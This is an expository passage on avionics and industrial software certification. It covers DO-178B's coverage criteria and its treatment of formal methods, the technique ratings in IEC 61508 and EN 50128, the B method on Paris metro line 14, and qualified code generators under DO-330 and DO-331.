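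When tests leave some code unexercised, engineers must find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing. The code may also be dead (unreachable and there by mistake) or deactivated (left in deliberately for another configuration). Testers are not allowed to fill the gap by reading the code and writing a test to match, because such a test compares the code with itself and cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer overlooked. DO-178A had called for tests based on the code's structure, but DO-178B dropped them.

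Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision, such as the expression in an "if" statement, to come out both true and false. MC/DC further requires evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The fire example has three conditions. A means that the first detector reports a fire, B that the second does, and C that the pilot has pulled the handle. The program closes the fuel valve if (A and B) or C is true. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

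| Test | A | B | C | Valve closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Decision coverage would need only tests 1 and 2, and a program that checked only the first detector would pass both.

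A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With three conditions the saving is small, at four tests instead of eight, but some avionics code contains much longer decisions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in level A equipment from two aircraft models. Four-fifths had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. Testing all of the almost 69 billion combinations of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

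If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes A and (B or C), all four tests still give the right answers and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. Yet the pilot's handle now works only if the first detector has reported a fire. A tester who follows the requirement would probably pull the handle with both detectors silent, which would expose the mistake. DO-178B therefore had testers derive tests from the requirements and used coverage only to check those tests. A proof that the code matches the requirement would cover all eight combinations of inputs.

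The number of tests also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. If one line computes "A and B" and the next combines the result with C, tests 1, 2 and 4 achieve MC/DC on both lines and test 3 is unnecessary, although the program behaves identically. DO-178B's definition of MC/DC also required engineers to vary one condition while holding the others fixed, which is impossible in a decision such as (A and B) or (A and C), where changing one A changes the other. According to Pothon, authorities in practice accepted a looser reading, in which engineers show by logic that the other conditions could not have caused the change in outcome. DO-178C later adopted this reading officially.

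### What DO-178B said about formal methods

DO-178B covered formal methods near the end, in Section 12.3, "Alternative Methods", rather than in its main text. The section also covered other methods, such as relying on a product's record in service. An earlier draft had said, under reviews and analyses, that an analysis might use a formal proof of correctness, but Rushby's 1993 report, which reproduces the passages on the subject, shows that the committee removed the sentence.

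Section 12.3 explained that the main text left out alternative methods because they were not mature enough in 1992 or had limited use in airborne software, and that the omission was not meant to restrict them. An alternative method could help satisfy one or more objectives but could not replace the whole set. The applicant had to show that the method satisfied the objectives. The certification plan had to describe how the method would affect the development process and its documents, and why the system would still meet its safety objectives. The certification authority had to agree to all of this.

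The subsection on formal methods was favourable in tone. It stated that, at their most thorough, they could be equivalent to exhaustive analysis of a system against its requirements. It also called them "complementary to testing". It then described three choices:

- **Stages.** The applicant could start with formal high-level requirements and prove each stage against the one before, down to the source code, or cover only some consecutive stages.
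- **Requirements.** Suitable ones were safety-related, could be expressed in discrete mathematics, or involved complex behaviour such as several computers coordinating with one another.
- **Rigour.** The mildest form was a formal specification without proofs, followed by proofs by hand, and then by proofs that a tool generates or checks.

DO-178B described for applicants what formal methods were and where they might help, but not what a finished proof should contain or how an authority should judge one.

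### Why the clause was hard to use

DO-178B left some room for formal methods in the early stages. It already accepted analysis of requirements, architecture and source code, and Brown and colleagues treat a formal method applied there as one kind of analysis. Much of the potential saving, however, was in testing. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), written by tool makers and engineers from the French aircraft industry, reports that projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. A company that proved its source code correct but still ran every test added the cost of the proof without saving anything on testing.

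The testing objectives were hard to satisfy without testing because they required correct test procedures, correct test results, tests for every requirement and a measure of how much of the code the tests had run. A proof does not execute the program, so it does not produce a coverage percentage. Section 6 allowed other means for requirements that engineers could not verify by running the software in a realistic environment, but that exception did not apply to code that they could test.

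The applicant therefore had to argue that a proof served the same purpose as the test it replaced, and DO-178B did not state the purpose of most objectives. Rushby's 2011 paper uses MC/DC to show why this mattered. Its obvious purpose is thorough testing, but because the tests come from the requirements and coverage is measured on the code, the objective also forces companies to write very detailed requirements and exposes unreachable code. A proof might serve the first purpose better than testing does and contribute nothing to the other two, so an authority that accepted it could weaken the standard without noticing.

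The FAA did not publish general advice on arguing for alternative methods until January 2011, eighteen years after it had recognised DO-178B. *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011) asked applicants to describe the intent of each objective they wanted to meet differently, to provide evidence, such as research findings or industry practice, that their alternative gave the same level of assurance, and to reach agreement with the FAA before starting the work. The circular warned that a late proposal could extend the schedule, and that other authorities might refuse an alternative the FAA had accepted, which was a serious risk for manufacturers that sold aircraft worldwide.

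The largest risk was that the company would have to train people, buy or build tools and write formal contracts before it had a result to show. If the authority was not satisfied, the company would still have to write and run the tests, late in the project and on top of what it had already spent. The authority's staff might also lack the knowledge to judge a proof. In his 1993 report, Rushby assumed that FAA certifiers had no previous exposure to formal methods.

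DO-178B still allowed formal methods. Airbus persuaded the authorities to accept proofs in place of some tests on the A380, although this was apparently "not a trivial matter" (Joyce 2011, *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*). Other companies could, without special permission, use formal methods privately to find errors early and then test in the usual way. But only a company with a long-term plan and several aircraft over which to spread the cost had much reason to seek certification credit for a proof.

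### The decision to revise

DO-178B's safety record did not force a change to the standard. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared, no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. Their statement does not cover deaths caused by faulty requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a flight control function acted on a single faulty sensor, as its design allowed. It is also unclear how much DO-178B contributed to the safety record. Rushby thought the standard effective but also pointed to the industry's few and experienced suppliers, its slow pace of change and its careful investigation of accidents.

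The pressure to revise DO-178B came from new technology and users' complaints. Companies were generating code from design models and adopting object-oriented languages, and DO-178B gave them little guidance on either. Its rules on tool qualification, the evidence that a tool can be trusted, were also hard to apply. Industrial companies asked for a plain statement that formal methods were acceptable. Joyce, who served on the subgroup that dealt with formal methods, quotes one complaint that there was "no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project". Its writer wanted the standard to explain how to handle formal methods when a project used them, without recommending them, and noted that IEC 61508 already recognised them.

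Joyce lists other likely motives. Engineers were growing uneasy about the limits of testing as avionics became more complex, particularly since several functions had begun to share one computer. Suppliers and tool makers had invested in formal methods, and other industries had used them successfully.

RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee in December 2004, and it first met in March 2005. Its formal methods subgroup had to address objectives worded in terms of tests, which blocked credit for proof, and complex software that was hard to verify with existing methods. The subgroup's members came from organisations including Airbus, Dassault, Rockwell Collins, NASA, the FAA, EASA and Praxis, which had built SHOLIS.

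The committee's instructions were to keep the objectives, keep them independent of any particular technology and consider the cost to industry. According to Pothon, the main aim was to improve the standard "without raising the bar", because users thought that DO-178B already struck a good balance between effort and confidence. The committee was therefore never likely to require proof. It put its rules for formal methods in a separate supplement, DO-333, which applies only to companies that choose to use formal methods for certification credit.

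The committee also had to write down the reason for each objective so that applicants would no longer have to guess. Pothon reports that the committee meant to do this early, to help settle arguments over the main text, but finished too late. The explanations appeared in a companion document, DO-248C. The full revision, planned for 2008, came out in December 2011.

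## IEC 61508 and its graded lists of methods (1998 and 2010)

DO-178B mentioned formal methods near the end and left each applicant to justify using them. IEC 61508 instead listed them among the ordinary techniques of software development and rated how strongly they were recommended at each safety integrity level (SIL). The IEC published the first edition of the software rules in December 1998 and the second in April 2010.

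The standard has seven parts. Part 1 sets general requirements, Part 2 covers hardware, Part 3 covers software and Part 4 contains definitions. The other three give examples and explanations, including an overview of the techniques listed in Part 3.

### A standard for other committees to build on

The IEC classes Parts 1 to 4 as a "basic safety publication". According to the second edition of Part 3, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), a technical committee writing a standard for one industry has to use the basic publication wherever it applies, but the requirements bind that industry only where the new standard refers to them or includes them.

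The arrangement exists because similar computers, sensors and valves protect very different kinds of plant. The IEC expected a common source to keep principles and terms consistent across industries, improving safety and reducing costs. But the right measures for a system depend on its hazards and complexity, which a general committee cannot know in advance, so IEC 61508 does not state which SIL any particular safety function needs.

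Standards that build on IEC 61508 include IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery, EN 50128 for railways and ISO 26262 for cars. The ratings in Part 3 therefore gave several other committees a starting point, which they were free to change. A manufacturer whose industry has no standard of its own can apply IEC 61508 directly.

### Failure targets and the problem of software

*The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal*, by Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward, gives the failure targets for all four SILs, both for functions that act only occasionally, like an emergency shut-off, and for those that act often or continuously, like a speed control.

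| SIL | Occasional use: average probability of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous use: probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A company may not claim a lower probability of failure for a single system than the bottom of the SIL 4 range. The 2010 edition adds that this limit represents what engineers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems, and that simple designs might do better.

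Engineers can use measured failure rates to check a hardware design against its target, but software mistakes cause what the standard calls systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions arise. The 2010 edition states that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still allows a company to claim that a safety function has met its target if the company has met all the standard's requirements. A SIL 3 label on a continuously running controller thus implies fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, although nobody has measured the software's contribution.

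Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, reports that many members of the national committees saw no alternative, because testing could not demonstrate the required failure rates. By the arithmetic in the 1993 papers on testing, showing even the loosest SIL 1 limit with 99 per cent confidence would take more than 52 years without a failure. The loosest SIL 3 limit would take more than 5,000 years.

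The case against measurement is weaker for functions that act only occasionally. About 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure would support the upper limit of SIL 3 with the same confidence, and at ten minutes each they would take about a month. The simulations would have to resemble real emergencies closely, and any change to the program would restart the count. The first edition listed this kind of statistical testing as one technique among many, with its strongest rating at SIL 4, but did not make it the measure of success.

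### The ratings for formal methods

Part 3 has ten main tables, each for one activity, such as specifying requirements, designing the architecture or verifying the result. Each row rates a technique at each SIL as highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), neither recommended nor advised against (a dash) or not recommended (NR). The first edition, for example, rated the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as NR from SIL 2 upwards.

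The ratings below come from the IEC's 1997 draft of Part 3, a late draft of the first edition. They show how the committee treated diagrams and tables compared with mathematics.

| Activity | Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying software safety requirements | Semi-formal methods | R | R | HR | HR |
| Specifying software safety requirements | Formal methods | – | R | R | HR |
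| Designing the architecture | Semi-formal methods | R | R | HR | HR |
| Designing the architecture | Formal methods | – | R | R | HR |
| Detailed design and coding | Semi-formal methods | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Detailed design and coding | Formal methods | – | R | R | HR |
| Module testing | Formal verification | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Verification | Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |

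Hennell and colleagues report the same ratings for formal proof in the published edition. The 2010 revision kept the requirements ratings at the top two levels, according to The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors and developers. The guide lists semi-formal methods as highly recommended at SIL 3 and formal methods at SIL 4. The 2010 edition also added formal verification to the list for module testing.

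For every activity, IEC 61508 gives formal methods its strongest rating only at SIL 4, while semi-formal methods receive it starting at SIL 3 or lower. Some industries avoid SIL 4, so many developers never work at a level where the standard strongly recommends proof.

The categories are broad. The semi-formal methods are function block diagrams, sequence diagrams, data flow diagrams, state machines, Petri nets and truth tables. Some of these, such as truth tables, have an exact meaning. The examples of formal methods are mainly specification notations, such as Z, VDM and CSP, and formal proof is a separate row in another table. A company could therefore satisfy the entry for formal methods by writing its requirements in Z, without proving anything.

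### What "highly recommended" obliges a developer to do

A developer may leave out a highly recommended technique, but must write down the reasons during safety planning and get the assessor to agree to them. The same applies to using a technique rated "not recommended". The definition of "recommended" has no such condition, so a developer at SIL 2 or SIL 3 can normally leave out formal methods without explaining why.

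The assessor must be more independent at higher SILs. At SIL 1 an independent person is enough. At SIL 3 a separate department may be enough, but a separate organisation is more appropriate if the design is novel or complex, or if the team has no experience of similar designs. At SIL 4 the assessor must belong to a separate organisation.

Techniques in the tables that share a number and differ only by a letter are alternatives or equivalents, and the developer has to satisfy only one of them. In the requirements table, semi-formal methods are 2a and formal methods are 2b. Read literally, the rule lets a developer specify the requirements with state diagrams and omit formal methods even at SIL 4, where both kinds of method are highly recommended.

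The 61508 Association takes a stricter view. In its guide, it treats formal methods at SIL 4 as an addition to the SIL 3 requirements and directs assessors to look for evidence that the developer used a formal method rigorously to specify the safety function. But the guide does not cover SIL 4 fully, and the Association warns that it needs further work before anyone relies on it at that level, the only one where the standard strongly favours formal methods.

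Formal proof has a stronger position in the verification table because it has its own number and no lettered alternative. A SIL 4 developer who omits it would have to justify the omission. But the 1997 draft states that verification needs both static evidence, such as reviews and proofs, and dynamic evidence from running the program. A SIL 4 developer who proves a module correct still has to test it, and the tables include no option to substitute one for the other.

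The draft states that selecting techniques from the tables does not guarantee the required safety integrity, and that no formula for combining techniques could suit every application. Assessors should also ask whether the chosen methods fit together and suit the problem, and whether the developers fully understand them. Critics found this advice too vague, and Hennell and colleagues note that the link between a set of techniques and a target failure probability is not obvious.

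### The 2010 annex on properties

The second edition kept the tables but introduced systematic capability, a rating for how well the development of a component guards against design faults. A supplier can therefore state how demanding a safety function its software is fit for without knowing which product will contain the software. The edition also turned the detailed tables in Annex B, including the list of semi-formal methods, from binding text into guidance.

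The largest addition was Annex C, nearly 40 pages on the properties that each technique should help to achieve. For a requirements specification, these include completeness, correctness, freedom from ambiguity and the possibility of testing every requirement. According to The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Meeting IEC 61508 Part 3*, the annex is meant as a framework for justifying techniques that the tables do not list. A developer can argue that an unlisted technique achieves a property at least as well as a listed one.

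To compare techniques, the annex uses an informal scale of rigour:

| Rigour | What supports the claim that the software has the property | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Few or no objective criteria for acceptance | Testing based on judgement, field trials |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence, with any exceptions justified | Tests with measured coverage, checklists with measured coverage |
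| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the software has the property | Formal proof, keeping to design rules that guarantee the property |

The suggested minimum is R1 at SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available at SIL 3, and the highest rigour available at SIL 4.

The tables list "formal proof" beside other named techniques without giving a reason to prefer it. The annex does give a reason, placing formal proof in the top class because of the kind of evidence it provides.

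The practical effect is limited, though. Annex C is guidance, and it cautions against mechanical use because improving one property can harm another. Defensive programming, for example, adds checks that make a program less simple. The scale also does not call for proof at SIL 3, where R2 is sufficient. It points clearly to proof only at SIL 4, where the requirement is the "highest rigour available", and only for properties that developers know how to prove.

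### A choice at SIL 3

Suppose a team is writing SIL 3 software that closes a valve when tank pressure rises too high and keeps it closed until an operator presses a reset button. The team has to choose between a semi-formal and a formal specification.

For the semi-formal version, an engineer draws a state diagram with two boxes, "open" and "closed". High pressure moves the system from open to closed, and the reset button moves it back. Drawing this diagram counts as using a highly recommended technique. Under the 61508 Association's guide, the assessor then checks, among other things, that the team has stated which type of state machine it is using, that the requirements cover what the system needs and that testers can trace tests to each requirement.

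For the formal version, the team writes the same behaviour in a notation such as Z, along with the ordinary-language description that Part 3 always requires. The programmers must be able to read the notation, and under the guide the assessor checks that they can. The assessor must also be able to judge the result. Using a formal method is only "recommended" at SIL 3, and it does not reduce the testing, because functional tests are highly recommended whatever the form of the specification.

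The draft explains that highly recommended techniques prevent faults more effectively than recommended ones, other things being equal. By that explanation, the ratings in this table would mean that diagrams prevent faults better than mathematical notation at SIL 3, which is odd, because a formal notation removes ambiguities that a diagram can leave. The ratings probably reflect what companies could manage as well as what worked best.

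IEC's 1997 draft of Part 6, which shows how to apply the tables, includes two examples that make little or no use of formal methods. The SIL 3 example is a shut-down system with more than 30,000 lines of newly written code. Its developers specify it with block, sequence and state diagrams. They use formal methods "only exceptionally" for requirements, not at all for the architecture, and only for some very basic components in detailed design. They limit formal proof in the same way. The SIL 2 example, a controller for a chemical plant, uses no formal methods because its engineers program it in ladder logic, a graphical language based on relay circuits.

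The valve example shows the drawback of the easy choice. If the operator presses reset while the pressure is still high, the diagram moves the system back to "open", and the valve opens. An engineer could not have proved the property "the valve is never open while the pressure is high", and a model checker would have reported the sequence that breaks it: the pressure rises, the valve closes, the operator presses reset. The fix is to let the reset work only when the pressure is normal.

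A careful reviewer might also notice the mistake. The team could also keep its diagram, define exactly what every arrow means and run a model checker on it. For SIL 3, the 61508 Association's guide accepts exhaustive analysis of the states as one way to show that a specification is correct. The project would then in effect be using formal verification, though its compliance documents would record a semi-formal method. The tables therefore encourage precise diagrams and good tools much more than specification languages that few engineers know.

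### Railways and metro line 14

The railway version of IEC 61508 recommends formal methods more strongly. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, published it in 2001 as EN 50128, which covers railway control and protection software. *An Introduction to Formal Methods for the Development of Safety-critical Applications* (Haxthausen, 2010) explains that the lists in EN 50128 grade techniques as required, highly recommended, recommended, not recommended or forbidden. EN 50128 does not require formal methods at any of its five levels, but at the two highest it highly recommends them for requirements specification, design, verification and validation. IEC 61508 gave them that rating only at its top level.

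The best-known railway proofs originated with a customer, RATP, which runs the Paris metro, rather than with the standard. In 1989 a system called SACEM began controlling train speeds on RER line A, a busy commuter line. Its developers wrote a formal specification of the software and proved that the procedures in the code met their contracts. They then checked by hand that the contracts agreed with the specification. They found 12 differences between the informal specification and the program. Haxthausen reports that this experience convinced RATP to demand formal methods in its next tender, for line 14.

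Line 14 opened in 1998 as the first driverless line in Paris. The supplier, Matra Transport, used the B method, in which engineers write an abstract model of the required behaviour and refine it in steps until it is close to a program, proving at each step that the more detailed version agrees with the previous one. Matra applied B to the safety-critical parts of the train protection software, which controlled the running and stopping of trains and the opening of train and platform doors. It then translated the final model into Ada.

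Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the B method, later said the project had about 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proofs. That is roughly one proof for every three lines of Ada, about the same ratio as for SHOLIS, the British naval system, whose program was a third the size.

According to Haxthausen, the engineers found many errors while doing the proofs. Later tests on the development computer, the target computer and the line itself found no errors in the software, and nobody had reported one in service by 2007. The team dropped unit testing, which SHOLIS had kept, and stayed within its original budget.

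These results should be read with some caution. Much of the published evidence comes from people who worked on the project, and no second team built the same software by conventional means for comparison. The proofs covered only the safety-critical parts, and a mistake in the abstract model would have passed through every later step. But the absence of known errors in a program of this size after proof is strong evidence that the method works on software of this kind.

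Railway signalling also suits formal verification because much of its logic consists of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a signal is green or a section of track is occupied. Haxthausen describes how her group used a model checker to analyse the relay-based signalling at a Danish station. The tool verified all 142 properties they wanted, including that trains could not collide or derail.

Like Britain's Ministry of Defence, RATP was the buyer and could require proof in the contract. RATP also helped to solve the problem of tools that had troubled British suppliers. Before the development, RATP, Matra and the software company Stéria made the B method and its tools usable by an industrial team and worked out how to fit the method into Matra's existing organisation. Matra's successor, Siemens Transportation Systems, could then use B again for the driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport,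 which opened in 2007, and gave the safety-critical software to a specialist company, ClearSy.

Haxthausen wrote her account for the Danish railway authority while Denmark was preparing to replace its entire signalling system. By then, suppliers seeking certification at the highest levels of EN 50128 were expected to use formal methods.

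## Design models and qualified code generators in avionics (1990s–2011, with later use)

While the engineers of Paris metro line 14 refined a mathematical model into a program and proved each step, aircraft makers mostly drew their software as executable diagrams. They ran the diagrams on desktop computers to see how they behaved and used a tool to generate source code from them. This practice, called model-based development, spread through avionics much faster than proof.

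Companies adopted code generators partly because control engineers already described their designs in block diagrams and state machines, which programmers then rewrote by hand in Ada or C. Generators automated the rewriting without requiring anyone to learn formal logic. DO-178B gave companies a stronger reason to use them, because it made hand-written source code expensive to check and let a company skip much of the checking if it could show that a tool produced the code reliably.

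### The reward for a trusted tool

When programmers write level A software by hand, each new version of the design requires repeating much of the source code review and the testing against low-level requirements. *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023), a handbook from Ansys, which sells a code generator, puts verification at up to 80 per cent of the development budget.

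Section 12.2 of DO-178B required a company to qualify a tool if the tool eliminated, reduced or automated a required step and nobody checked its output. The requirements depended on the harm a faulty tool could do. A development tool, such as a code generator, produces part of the software that flies and can introduce an error, so it had to meet the same objectives as the airborne software. A verification tool, such as one that measures test coverage, can only fail to detect an error, so the company had to show only that the tool did what its users required under normal conditions.

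Qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing airborne software, according to Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013). But a tool maker can do most of that work once and spread the cost over many customers. Contracts and proofs are specific to one program, so a company that chose proof paid for them itself. It also had to argue for certification credit under Section 12.3, which had no criteria for judging a proof, whereas Section 12.2 set out the requirements for a qualified tool.

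The certification authority also took less of a risk. A company with a qualified generator still tested the finished program against its high-level requirements, so the evidence about the code that flew looked much the same as before.

### SCADE, a diagram with an exact meaning

The best-known qualified generator in avionics is KCG, part of the design tool SCADE. SCADE's diagrams are a graphical form of Lustre, a programming language that researchers in Grenoble devised in the 1980s. Aérospatiale, the French partner in Airbus, already had its own diagram tool for the A320's flight control software. In the 1990s it developed SCADE with the software firm Verilog and the electrical company Merlin Gerin, which used a Lustre-based tool for nuclear plants. Airbus used SCADE for flight control software on later aircraft, including the A380.

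A Lustre program runs in steps. At each step it reads its inputs, computes its outputs and stores whatever it needs for the next step. Every variable stands for a sequence of values, one per step, and an equation defines each sequence. Take the rule from the earlier fire example, that a detector counts as reporting a fire only after three high readings in a row. Two equations are enough:

- count = if high then (0 → previous count) + 1, else 0
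- confirmed = (count ≥ 3)

The arrow supplies a starting value of 0 for the first step, when no previous count exists. With six readings, the equations give these results:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reading | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Confirmed | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The equations determine the result for every possible series of readings, so two engineers, a simulator and a code generator should all get the same result from the diagram. SCADE rejects diagrams whose equations do not determine a result. For example, the first count is undefined if the designer leaves out the starting value, and the variable depends on its own value in the same step if the designer writes "count" instead of "previous count". The Ansys handbook shows how the tool detects both mistakes.

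A design with an exact meaning can still be wrong. In this one, the count keeps rising while the readings stay high. If the program takes 25 readings a second and stores the count as a 16-bit integer, the count passes 32,767 after about 22 minutes and, on most processors, wraps round to −32,768. The program then stops reporting a fire that is still burning. KCG would reproduce this mistake in the generated code. The designer has to find it by review, simulation or analysis of the model, and fix it by stopping the count at three.

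### Simulink and the question of meaning

Simulink, made by the American company MathWorks, is the other main design tool. It began as a program for simulating control systems, and for years the simulator's behaviour was the only complete account of what a Simulink diagram meant. For example, SCADE rejects a loop in which a value depends on itself within one step, while Simulink by default tries to solve it numerically, so the answer can depend on the solver.

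Engineers at Rockwell Collins and Lockheed Martin and a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University reported in *Integration of Formal Analysis into a Model-Based Software Development Process* (Whalen, Cofer and colleagues, 2008) that the blocks in Simulink's library vary in formality. No model checker then available for Simulink could handle every block. Almost everything in SCADE could be analysed, except parts written in an outside language such as C.

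Miller (2009), in *Bridging the Gap Between Model-Based Development and Model Checking*, adds that makers of safety-critical systems routinely use only a safe subset of Simulink, which can usually be given a formal meaning. Whether a diagram counts as formal therefore depends as much on its blocks as on the tool. Running a diagram on selected inputs is testing rather than formal verification, even if the diagram is fully formal.

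DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on models, does not require this much. *High-Integrity Model-Based Development* identifies an unambiguous model as the key requirement. DO-331 uses the words "syntax" and "semantics" without defining them, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1039 Syntax and Semantics Definition for MBD Supplement* (2024) suggested borrowing the definitions in DO-333, the supplement on formal methods. The forum is a joint user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, and its papers explain the standards but have no official force. DO-333 defines semantics as the meaning of expressions "or how they are evaluated when executed". The second part of this definition would allow a notation whose meaning comes from running it.

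### DO-330 and the five qualification levels

DO-178B's two classes of tool were too coarse. The committee that wrote DO-178C moved the detailed guidance on qualifying tools into a separate document, DO-330, which other industries could also adopt. In DO-178C itself, three criteria and the level of the software determine how strictly a company must qualify a tool, expressed as a tool qualification level (TQL) from 1, the strictest, to 5.

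| Software level | Criterion 1: the tool could put an error into the software | Criterion 2: the tool could miss an error, and its result also justifies omitting other work | Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 1 covers the tools previously classed as development tools. Criteria 2 and 3 divide the former verification tools by how much a company claims from their results. A tool that checks source code against the company's coding rules falls under criterion 3 if the company claims only that the code follows the rules. A source code analyser falls under criterion 2 if the company also uses its results to justify dropping some later tests. Pothon attributes the stricter treatment of criterion 2 tools to DO-178C's reliance on several layers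 of checking. A criterion 2 claim removes one layer, so the tool has to be more trustworthy. Proof tools that replace tests can fall under criterion 2.

The levels differ greatly in the work they require. A TQL-1 tool must satisfy 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a reply to drone makers who feared that the rules would keep useful tools out of reach. Most tools are TQL-5, and a user can qualify one without any information about how it was developed. TQL-4 is harder because it requires documents describing everything the tool does, some detail of its architecture and evidence that it meets its requirements. A user who cannot get those documents may still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less certification credit for it.

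Pothon describes another way to reach a higher tool qualification level. A company can start at TQL-5 and record the results when engineers repeat the tool's work by other means. If a later check never finds an error, the record may support a request to drop that check and treat the tool as TQL-4.

A tool is qualified for a particular use on a particular system, not once for every aircraft, and each applicant has to state that use in its certification plan. DO-330 divides the work so that a supplier can prepare the reusable part. The supplier develops and tests the tool against its own statement of what users need, and the user adds local requirements and checks the tool as installed. If the workstation changes, the user can often repeat only the local checks.

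DO-330 did not end the confusion. Of the 26 public papers listed by RTCA's *Forum for Aeronautical Software*, 11 concern tool qualification.

### What a qualified generator saves

The committee argued at length over how much credit to give a qualified code generator. Its answer is in an explanatory, non-binding appendix to DO-330, which starts from the fact that a generator does not verify the model. In Pothon's phrase, qualification shows that "What is in the model is in the code", meaning only that the translation is complete and correct.

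On that basis, an applicant can claim the six objectives that otherwise require engineers to review source code. These objectives require the code to comply with the low-level requirements and the architecture, be verifiable, follow the coding standard, trace to the requirements, and be accurate and consistent. Engineers still have to work out the worst-case running time and memory use after generating the code, and confirm that the generator processed the whole model.

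Testing the compiled program against the low-level requirements is a separate cost, and the appendix describes three approaches to it:

- **Tests from the model.** Testers write cases from the low-level requirements in the model, as they would for hand-written code.
- **Tests from the requirements above the model.** Testers write cases from the requirements that the designers used to build the model, and these cases also exercise the low-level requirements.
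- **Tests during tool qualification.** The company tests a representative set of models and the code generated from them, and relies on that evidence for the project's own model.

The last approach saves the most effort because the company does the work once instead of repeating it for every version of the software. It also requires the strongest evidence, because the company has to show that its sample is equivalent to the tests it replaces. This is difficult if the project combines blocks in ways that the sample does not.

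A generator's qualification extends only to the source code, which still has to be compiled. According to the forum's 2020 paper, projects typically do not qualify the compiler because tests of the finished software check the compiler's output. Ansys supplies a compiler verification kit with KCG so that users can also check the compiler on the kind of code KCG produces.

Companies can leave a code generator unqualified, and so avoid TQL-1, by checking its output with a second tool. The checker cannot introduce an error into the software, so it has to meet far fewer objectives. Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues (2020), in *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process*, use this arrangement at the Technical University of Munich. One MathWorks tool generates code from Simulink, and another, Simulink Code Inspector, compares the code with the diagram. According to Pothon,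 the checker must cover every objective that the applicant claims, the unqualified tool must not interfere with the checker, and a single mistake, for example in a shared library, must not affect both tools.

### DO-331 and the limits on checking a model

RTCA's *Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), or DO-331, adapts DO-178C's objectives to projects that use models. RTCA published it with DO-178C in December 2011, and EUROCAE published the European edition, *Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012), the following January.

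DO-331 distinguishes specification models, which express high-level requirements without design details, from design models, which express low-level requirements, architecture or both. Engineers can generate code from a design model. One model cannot serve as both, because reviewers would have no separate requirements to check the design against.

Every model therefore needs requirements that are defined outside it. If the designer of the fire detector logic types 2 instead of 3 in the second equation, the generated code will still match the model. If a tool then derives test cases and expected results from the same model, the expected result will be confirmation after two readings, and the program will pass all the tests with full coverage. Only a check against the original requirement of three high readings in a row will expose the error.

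The requirements from which a design model is developed can come from different stages of a project. Engineers commonly write the high-level software requirements in text and build the model from them. Dmitriev and colleagues follow another of the examples in DO-331 and go directly from written system requirements to design models in Simulink. This removes a layer of documents, but also a stage at which a reviewer might have noticed a misunderstanding.

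#### Credit for simulation

Simulation lets engineers find errors before any code exists, and DO-331 allows it as evidence for some objectives. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1002* (2018), a paper clarifying the supplement's tables of objectives, lists these objectives. For both high-level and low-level requirements, simulation can help show that they comply with the requirements above them, are accurate and consistent, can be verified and use accurate algorithms. For the architecture, it can support compatibility with the high-level requirements, consistency and verifiability. It does not count as evidence of traceability, conformity to standards or compatibility with the target computer, which a simulation on a desktop machine does not address.

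An applicant who uses simulation in this way has to meet three extra objectives, which cover reviews of the simulation cases, procedures and results. The applicant still has to show that the simulation satisfies the original objectives. The forum published its paper to make this clear, because some readers could take DO-331's notes to mean that the reviews replaced those objectives.

Dmitriev and colleagues run the same simulation cases on the model, the generated code and the target hardware. This saves labour, but any misunderstanding in the cases carries over to every run.

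#### Model coverage

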